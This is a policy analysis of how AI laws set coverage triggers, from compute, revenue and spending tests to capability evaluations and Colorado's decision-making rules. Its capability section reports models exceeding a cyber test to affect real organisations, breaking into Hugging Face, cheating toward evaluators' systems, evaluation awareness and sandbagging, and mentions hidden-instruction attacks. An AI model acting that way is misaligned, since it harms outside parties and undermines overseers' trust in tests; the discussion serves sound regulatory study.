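The enacted state laws use revenue instead of cost for their stricter tier. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the committee added a revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The threshold was initially $100 million and rose to $500 million before the bill passed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act covered developers whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million in total. The amended act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold instead.

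New York also imposes more duties than California does on developers that meet the revenue test. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. If the company is private, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of running the state office that administers the law.

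A revenue threshold is easy to administer because companies already calculate revenue for their accounts, and auditors often check it. Revenue is also a rough guide to which companies can afford to comply.

But revenue doesn't always reflect a developer's resources. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". An AI company can raise billions of dollars from investors and spend most of it on training before it sells anything. Under the state laws, such a company would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties, however large its models.

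The revenue test also counts gross revenue from every line of business, including that of affiliates (companies under common control). A small AI laboratory owned by an oil company could therefore be a large frontier developer from its first big training run, while an independent laboratory with more cash might not be.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026 but not enacted, tries to address this by combining revenue with spending. Its lowest tier uses the same 10^26 test as the states, and the two higher tiers add financial tests. Each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

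| Tier | Financial test, over the past 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration and fees; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
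| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with reports at least every six months |

The dollar amounts are three-year totals, so a developer with steady spending qualifies as large at about $333 million a year and as very large at about $3.3 billion a year. Affiliates count toward these totals too, and a developer recalculates them on the first day of every month. Once the law is fully in operation, a developer that enters a higher tier would have 90 days to take on most of the new duties.

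The bill defines AI development spending broadly, as money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. This covers more than frontier models, so if a carmaker had trained a frontier model, its self-driving research would probably count too. The list doesn't include the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large for a popular chatbot.

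The bill requires outside verification, its more demanding review, only for the few companies with the most money. An auditor of a large developer mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. A verifier of a very large developer must judge whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as reducing catastrophic risk to the point where the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore pass an audit but fail verification.

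The bill is also stricter than California's law toward the lowest tier of developers. Any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. In California, only large frontier developers face the equivalent penalty.

Spending mostly determines which companies fall in the large tier. The revenue requirement averages less than $17 million a year, which almost any established AI company would meet. It mainly excludes laboratories that sell almost nothing, which is hard to justify in a law about catastrophic risk. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on models it keeps to itself would have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

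### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper makes the fullest case for using the company as the trigger. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office. The paper offers sample statutory language that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The test has no compute threshold or revenue requirement. Because it includes planned spending, a company can know whether it is covered before it trains anything.

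One argument for a high spending threshold is that it spares start-ups the burden of regulation, which reduces the pressure on small companies to merge with large ones or sell themselves to them. Another is that it saves the time of the few government regulators who understand AI.

They also think that many of the risks come from the company rather than any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. The developer might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends on the staff, strategies and other software involved as well as the model.

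Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has both a capable agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. A rule applied to each model on its own could easily miss the danger of combining them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers resemble banks more than drug manufacturers. American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't usually make that pill riskier. It regulates finance largely at the level of the firm, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer similarly keeps changing its models and has to keep defending them against new attacks.

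A company-level rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust their models. A covered company could report at regular intervals, rather than with each new model, on the capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or using.

These last benefits come from the duties a law imposes, while the trigger mainly affects who has those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law can use a model-based trigger and then regulate the whole company. SB 53 does roughly that by requiring large frontier developers in California to address security, internal governance and internal use in their frameworks.

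The following hypothetical companies have each trained one model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and each company's revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years.

| Company | Annual revenue | Annual spending on AI development | Large under California and New York law? | Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
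| Start-up | $40 million | $200 million | No | Frontier developer | No |
| Laboratory with no products | None | $2 billion | No | Frontier developer | Yes |
| Retailer | $90 billion | $300 million | Yes | Frontier developer | No |
| Established AI company | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | Very large | Yes |

All three approaches give the same result for the start-up and the established AI company. They differ on the laboratory and the retailer, and the spending test seems to give the better answer for both. Anthropic's federal framework, which accepts either AI revenue or AI research spending, would give the same results as Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach in all four cases.

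The California Report (Bommasani et al.) is more sceptical of company-level tests. It points out that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be fairly small by conventional measures such as head count, and it warns about "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore what is particular to AI. This warning applies fully to head count and quite well to total revenue. It applies less to spending on AI research, a measure designed for the industry, which leaves out a retailer that does little such research. Part of the objection still applies to spending, because a company can build an influential model without spending very much.

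### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Press reports put the training cost at about $6 million. If that figure is right and complete, no proposed size test would have covered R1, one of the most talked-about models of the year.

The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. SB 1047 would have required much the same calculation, and the result is about an eighteenth of the bill's $100 million threshold.

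DeepSeek disclosed that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. The two figures are compatible because the hardware estimate is closer to the cost of building a company that can do such a run cheaply than to the price of a single run.

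*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues against letting developers count only the final training run, because excluding repeated computation and abandoned experiments would let them hide much of their work from the regulator. It also recommends counting the computation used for preparing data and for any "teacher" model used in distillation. These rules would raise the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

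DeepSeek's V3 would narrowly pass the Michigan bill's $5 million threshold for a single model, but the company would need the equivalent of about eighteen such training runs to reach $100 million in a year. The bill counts compute used on foundation models the company has developed, so it is unclear whether failed experiments would count toward the $100 million.

The dispute over the $6 million figure weakens the claim that R1 shows a very small company can match the leaders, because DeepSeek may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars overall. R1 is better evidence against a test based on the cost of a single training run, since a well-funded developer can still train a model cheaply. A threshold of a few hundred million dollars in total spending might have caught DeepSeek, while a training-cost threshold low enough to catch V3 would also have covered many harmless models.

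The spending thresholds under discussion are higher than that. Ball and Ramakrishnan name DeepSeek among the "frontier AI companies", yet their sample threshold of $1 billion a year would probably have missed it. The amount is only an illustration, and legislators could lower it. But they also accept the broader objection that very dangerous abilities may one day spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those developers, and suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They argue that the largest companies would still need their own rules. This seems right, but some other law would have to cover the next model like DeepSeek's R1.

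### Number of users

A count of users measures how many people a failure could reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending test, but they describe how such a failure could happen. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users would handle billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker who learned to trick it, for example by hiding instructions on web pages it reads, could make many other systems fail at once, even if the model had no ability to design weapons. For this kind of harm, the number of people and businesses that depend on a product indicates the risk much better than the developer's research budget does.

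The EU AI Act uses a count of business users as a secondary test. Bommasani and colleagues explain that when the European Commission considers adding a model below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk category, one factor is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Reaching that number doesn't activate duties by itself. It is a small number, but a business user may be a bank or a hospital group that builds the model into a service for its own customers.

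California's SB 942 applies to providers of generative AI systems that are available in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. These providers must offer a free tool for detecting their systems' output and put hidden marks in the images, video and audio the systems make. Because these duties are much narrower than a safety framework, a low threshold is easier to defend.

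The Digital Services Act's threshold is much higher, at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT now exceeds it. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, children and users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the Act's strictest tier. Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, reports that it is the first to fall under the Act, but the Act's general rules for search engines already applied to it.

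In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million users, nearly three times the threshold. The Commission was then starting its assessment and told reporters that it had to decide case by case, according to Euronews (2025). It designated the service ten months later, and the new duties begin about 15 months after OpenAI published that number. Developers released several generations of models in that time.

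It also matters who counts as a user. The Commission relies on companies' own figures, and OpenAI's latest figure of 159.1 million includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this is a fraction of the total, because many conversations don't involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but whether the heavier duties extend to the chat function is still unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If the Commission disagrees, the duties could largely exclude the part of ChatGPT that most people use, even though its popularity helped trigger them.

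User counts are also a poor measure of the risks that frontier laws mainly address. A specialised biology model with 200 users could be far more dangerous than a writing assistant with 20 million. A model also has no outside users while its developer is training it or using it internally, so a law triggered only by user counts would not cover a model that escaped from a test environment.

Users of open-weight models are the hardest to count. When someone downloads R1 and runs it on their own machines, DeepSeek may receive no record of that use. Download totals are a poor measure of users, since one company might download the model once and offer it to ten million customers, while an automated system might download it a thousand times without anyone using it. Users can also modify the model and distribute it under another name. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers may not have the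 information, and suggest that governments would need other ways to monitor the market.

Legislators can avoid part of the problem by counting a service's users instead of a model's, as the Digital Services Act does. A company that hosts DeepSeek's R1 and sells access to it knows how many customers it has. But the duties then fall on the host, which didn't train the model and may know little about how DeepSeek made it.

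## Model capability as a trigger

Legislators use compute, spending and user counts mostly as proxies for what a model can do and how far its effects could spread. A law can also use capability itself as the trigger, for example by applying to any model that can break into a company's network without human help. The European Union's AI Act includes a capability test but relies heavily on compute to make it workable. The American state laws use compute to determine which models they cover and leave it to developers to identify which capabilities are dangerous.

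### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

*Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to what the leading general-purpose models have shown. The definition doesn't mention danger, or specify how many capabilities have to match or how closely. Because the leading models keep improving, the standard keeps rising. Suppose a small model in 2028 finds software flaws as well as the best model of 2026 did. It would help an attacker about as much, though defenders may have improved by then. But it probably wouldn't have high-impact capabilities under the definition,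 because the best models of 2028 would be well ahead of it.

Few developers could apply that standard with confidence, so the Act adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act took effect and says benchmarks should supplement it. A model below 10^25 can still qualify based on its capabilities.

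Under Article 52, a company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the test or when the company learns that it will. Since the company knows its compute budget in advance, the two weeks can run out before training ends. The company may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks. The developer of a video generator, for instance, might show that its model can't write code or explain chemistry. The burden of proof is on the developer, so if its evidence falls short, the Commission must reject the argument and the model stays classified as one with systemic risk.

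The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, counts seven, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act's preamble also mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Only some of these measure ability, and the Commission weighs them together, without a fixed formula. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but it must give new reasons.

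A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act. Under *Article 90*, it may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts and adopts alerts by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, ask for safety measures or designate the model. The Commission appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts before then.

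On paper, the EU's law therefore covers small but highly capable models, which the American state laws do not. A developer that trains a model with less than 10^25 floating-point operations must still notify the Commission if the model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. But Article 51 sets no benchmarks or passing scores, so the developer could conclude in good faith that its model falls short. In practice, the Commission or the scientific panel would probably have to identify the model first.

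### Other ways to word the test

A law can also compare new models with those from a fixed year. *Legal Considerations* reproduces the version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could make that judgement before training, which partly solves the problem of timing. The test would also have kept covering new models that needed less compute to perform as well. Its weakness is that it would have covered more models every year, eventually including many ordinary ones that outperformed a 2024 model. Legislators later replaced it with the $100 million cost test, which narrowed the bill.

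President Biden's Executive Order 14110 described the dangerous abilities directly. Its general definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

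This wording most closely describes what legislators fear, and it doesn't depend on how good other models are. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier to making a weapon. The order avoided this dispute by using its interim compute figure to determine when the reporting duties applied.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish compute, capability and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is an initial filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and they argue that it should be a key trigger for extra safety measures before a company takes a big step such as a release. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. In theory it would be the ideal test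 of when a company needs more safeguards, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a company to depend on them.

Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers in both fields can work from long records of failures, which AI developers lack.

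Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A government or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

Suppose a government won't accept an AI model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Fifty criminal groups each try once a year, and without the model each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the total chance is about 0.05%. A model that can carry out a whole intrusion by itself might raise each group's chance to 1 in 10,000, and the total to about 0.5%. That 0.45-point increase exceeds the limit, so "can carry out a whole intrusion by itself" would become a capability threshold.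 If safeguards kept the model away from 45 of the 50 groups, the increase would fall to 0.045 points and the developer could release it.

The method is clear, but its inputs are guesses. If the model improved each group's odds only to 1 in 50,000, the increase would be 0.05 points and the developer would need no safeguards. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to prefer the lower estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Capability thresholds still require guesswork, but at an earlier stage, when nobody is waiting to launch a particular product.

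Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk society should accept. The American state laws only partly define that level. They specify a size of harm, such as more than 50 deaths, but for likelihood they require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

### Thresholds that developers set

California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own capability thresholds, so the state doesn't choose which abilities to test, which tests to use or what score crosses a threshold. Two companies could get the same score on the same test and reach opposite conclusions while both following their own frameworks.

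Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties particular safety measures to particular abilities, so the company has to judge whether a model has those abilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one biology exercise, expert teams used the model on research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second, higher biology threshold. Thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have counted as reaching it.

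The same review disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not reached a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluation group, had estimated days earlier that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Outsiders can at least see this disagreement because Anthropic published its reasoning. Under SB 53, though, the developer's own reading of its threshold normally determines which safeguards it applies.

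### Specifying a cyberattack test

If a legislature set the threshold itself, "can carry out a serious cyberattack" would not be enough. The law, or a regulator acting under it, would have to describe a test, which involves many choices. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI ran the test 43 times, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models switched off.

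The simulated network used to test a model may have three machines or 300, and it may run outdated software or have a security team watching for intruders. A model that can break into an undefended network may fail against an ordinary bank's, so a law triggered by success at an easy task would cover many models that pose little danger.

A model can do more in a test if it has internet access, which lets it look up known flaws and download hacking software, or if it gets more time and computing power for each attempt. The tester also has to decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards. Testing without them measures what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets round its refusals, while testing with them measures what an ordinary customer could do. For a coverage trigger, it seems better to switch them off, as Biden's order effectively did, because otherwise a developer could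 leave the law's scope by adding safeguards that later fail.

A capability trigger needs to specify a number of attempts as well as a success rate. If one success is enough to pass, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of passing in 10 attempts and an 89% chance in 43. Even with both numbers set, chance affects the result when a model's true success rate is close to the required rate. If the rule requires 10 successes in 50 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 15% will pass about one time in five.

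A developer that tests its own model knows it best but has a stake in the result. A government institute or licensed company is more independent but needs access to a version without safeguards. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate models itself. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would select independent experts to take part in these evaluations.

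A usable rule might cover any model that takes control of a specified 20-machine network in at least 10 of 50 attempts run by a licensed tester. The model would have its safeguards off, a standard set of hacking tools, no internet access and ten hours per attempt. This rule is much longer than "more than 10^26 operations", and a regulator would have to revise it often.

### Why use capability, and where it fails

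Capability tests may be worth the extra work, because capability is closer to danger than anything else a regulator can currently measure. *Legal Considerations* points out that rules built on several layers of proxies, such as compute thresholds, tend to drift from their purpose. A capability test removes one layer and treats an ability the same way whether it came from a huge training run, a clever method, distillation or longer reasoning during use. It can also cover a small biology model that a compute threshold would miss, and leave out a large video generator.

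The main drawback of a capability trigger is that test results come late, once there is a model to test. According to the preamble to the EU AI Act, a model's full range of abilities may be clearer after it is on the market. Testing is also getting harder to fit in before a release. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of compute are putting pressure on evaluators.

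A model can also do damage during the test that is supposed to show whether it is dangerous. In nine of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. If duties to contain a model began only after it had passed a hacking test, they would not have applied during either of these tests. This is a good reason to keep an early filter, such as compute, as the trigger for basic security duties, even in a law that relies on capability for everything else.

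Tests also can't distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one once the best models pass almost every item. When Anthropic announced the first Claude Mythos in April 2026, thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, skipped the published cyber evaluations because their results amounted to "yes". A saturated test can still work as a fixed threshold, since a model that passes has the ability in question. But it is little use for setting a higher tier or for applying the EU's definition, which requires comparing a model with the most advanced ones.

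Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model. Better instructions or software can turn a failure into a pass without any change to the model. In Anthropic's biology exercise, teams reported operational problems that may have come from the product and its tools. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could put little effort into testing, and an outsider who saw only the score might not be able to tell.

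Cheating can push scores the other way. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that no model could solve because its staff had misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. It did no damage, but it set off a security alert. An automatic score of zero would have shown only that the test was broken, not the more worrying behaviour.

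Independent testers would reduce the problem of developers evaluating their own models, but may not remove it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those models. A model that worked against its developer could sabotage the tools meant to detect that behavior.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something harmful, such as deceive its developer. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

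The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test affected a choice it made. It found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Nobody can correct the results without that information.

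The specific worry for a capability trigger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI's finding is only indirect evidence here because it concerns a different kind of test. But a model that can recognise one kind of test can probably recognise others, and sandbagging may be hard to spot. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the text in which models reason before answering. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

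Poor elicitation and sandbagging both make a model look weaker than it is. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks it, provided the tester has ruled out cheating. A legislature could allow for this by setting the score that triggers the law well below the level it considers dangerous. It could also require developers of models above some compute threshold to show that a low score reflects a lack of ability.

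### Mythos and the American access framework

In 2026 the US government began to act on models' capabilities, although no statute specified when it should do so. This started in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. According to thezvi, general access would have given attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to cybersecurity firms through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software first. SB 53 could not have required these restrictions, because it has no intervention trigger.

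On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and that a developer could then ask whether its unreleased model qualified. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that the agencies had 60 days to write criteria for "covered frontier models", and that developers of qualifying models could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft said 90 days. David Sacks said the order should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to every new version.

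This is a capability trigger, though formally it leads only to an invitation. By its express terms, the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But ten days later, on 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In effect, it made both models unavailable to everyone until 1 July.

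OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, more cautiously, giving it only to a small group of partners on 26 June. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly that the president can hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's without published standards or explicit authority from Congress to run a licensing system.

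The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) says outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. The think tank's article, which Conner also wrote and which is therefore not an independent assessment, suggests describing covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is almost the EU's definition, with the same moving standard, but it lacks the compute presumption that helps a European developer judge whether its model is probably covered.

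De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but wants the government to publish the level of ability that leads to a review. In export control, the government has long published figures such as the bit length of encryption so that companies can tell whether they need a licence, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The same approach seems workable for AI. The government could publish a threshold, for example that a review begins when a model can take over a defended network unaided, which would let a company plan its release. This carries much less risk than publishing the test questions, which developers could train models on and attackers might learn from.

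### Defining superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill in which capability would trigger a permanent ban. It would forbid companies to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". They had not yet formally introduced the bill in mid-September, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes the definition from a summary. The definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

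Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond any human's, but under the summary's wording a system that only matches humans would qualify. The summary as quoted also doesn't say which humans or which tasks. If the standard is an average person on a few tasks, existing models already meet it. If it is the best expert in every field, a system could be extremely dangerous and still fall outside the ban because it was mediocre at one thing. The bill's full text would need to specify a group of people, a set of tasks and a margin.

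The part about dominating humans is closer to the danger, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. A regulator would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and avoiding shutdown, and judge how they would work together. Koessler and colleagues consider this kind of risk estimate too unreliable to settle a decision by itself.

Timing is an even bigger problem for a ban on development. A company that learns its system is superintelligent only by testing it has already broken the law, and the system exists. To stop a project beforehand, officials would need an earlier measure, such as planned compute or the previous model's test results. Sanders and Casar also propose a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which could give the government time to work out such a measure. But the pause would need a definition of "advanced".

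## Consumer harm and the use of AI in decisions about people

Many AI laws apply because of what a business does with a system, such as choosing whom to hire or offering teenagers a chatbot that behaves like a friend. Training compute, revenue and capability, by contrast, describe a model or the company that built it. Laws based on use apply regardless of the model's size, and many of the duties fall on the business that uses the system, even if it had no part in building the system.

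Suppose a 40-person software company in Denver sells a program that reads résumés and scores applicants. Its model has 100 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is more than 80 million times higher, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is more than 8 million times higher, so the frontier laws don't apply. A retailer then uses the program to hire 20 of 1,000 applicants. A bad score can keep a qualified person from being hired there, and at several other employers if they buy the same program.

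### Colorado's original law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive AI law passed by an American state. It applied to any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, a job, a loan, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. The retailer's scores would have met that test even if a manager read every résumé, because a low score could have changed the manager's mind.

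The software company and the retailer would each have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects based on characteristics such as age, race or disability. The retailer would also have had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. It would have had to tell applicants about the software before deciding, and give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and a way to appeal.

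These duties applied whether or not anyone had been harmed. Harm mattered mainly because it triggered a reporting requirement. A developer that found its system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Colorado's law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state. xAI brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a federal judge halted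 enforcement later in April.

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of both bills in the state senate, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

### Colorado's replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Under the 2024 test, the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome. A score that a manager considered but that made no difference may therefore no longer count, though it probably would have under the earlier test.

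The bigger change is in the duties. The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and no longer requires impact assessments. Most of the remaining duties are to provide information. The software company must give the retailer documents on the program's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the program and, within 30 days of an "adverse outcome", describe the decision and the program's part in it. A rejected applicant can then ask to correct factual errors and have a person review the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable".

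Using the program therefore triggers the act's notice requirement, while only an adverse outcome triggers the requirement to explain. The outcome doesn't have to be unfair or mistaken, so the retailer would owe explanations to all 980 applicants it turned down with the program's help, including those any careful manager would have rejected.

The explanation people receive under Colorado's new act may disappoint them. In a Colorado Senate Democrats' press release, a sponsor said that someone denied housing or a job deserves to know "what criteria went into that decision". The 2024 law required the principal reasons for a decision, but the new act requires only a description of the decision and of the technology's role. The attorney general's first draft of the implementing rules would have restored the requirement to give principal reasons. The October draft removed it, according to Mondaq's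 *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), although the phrase "principal reasons" remained in several of the draft's examples.

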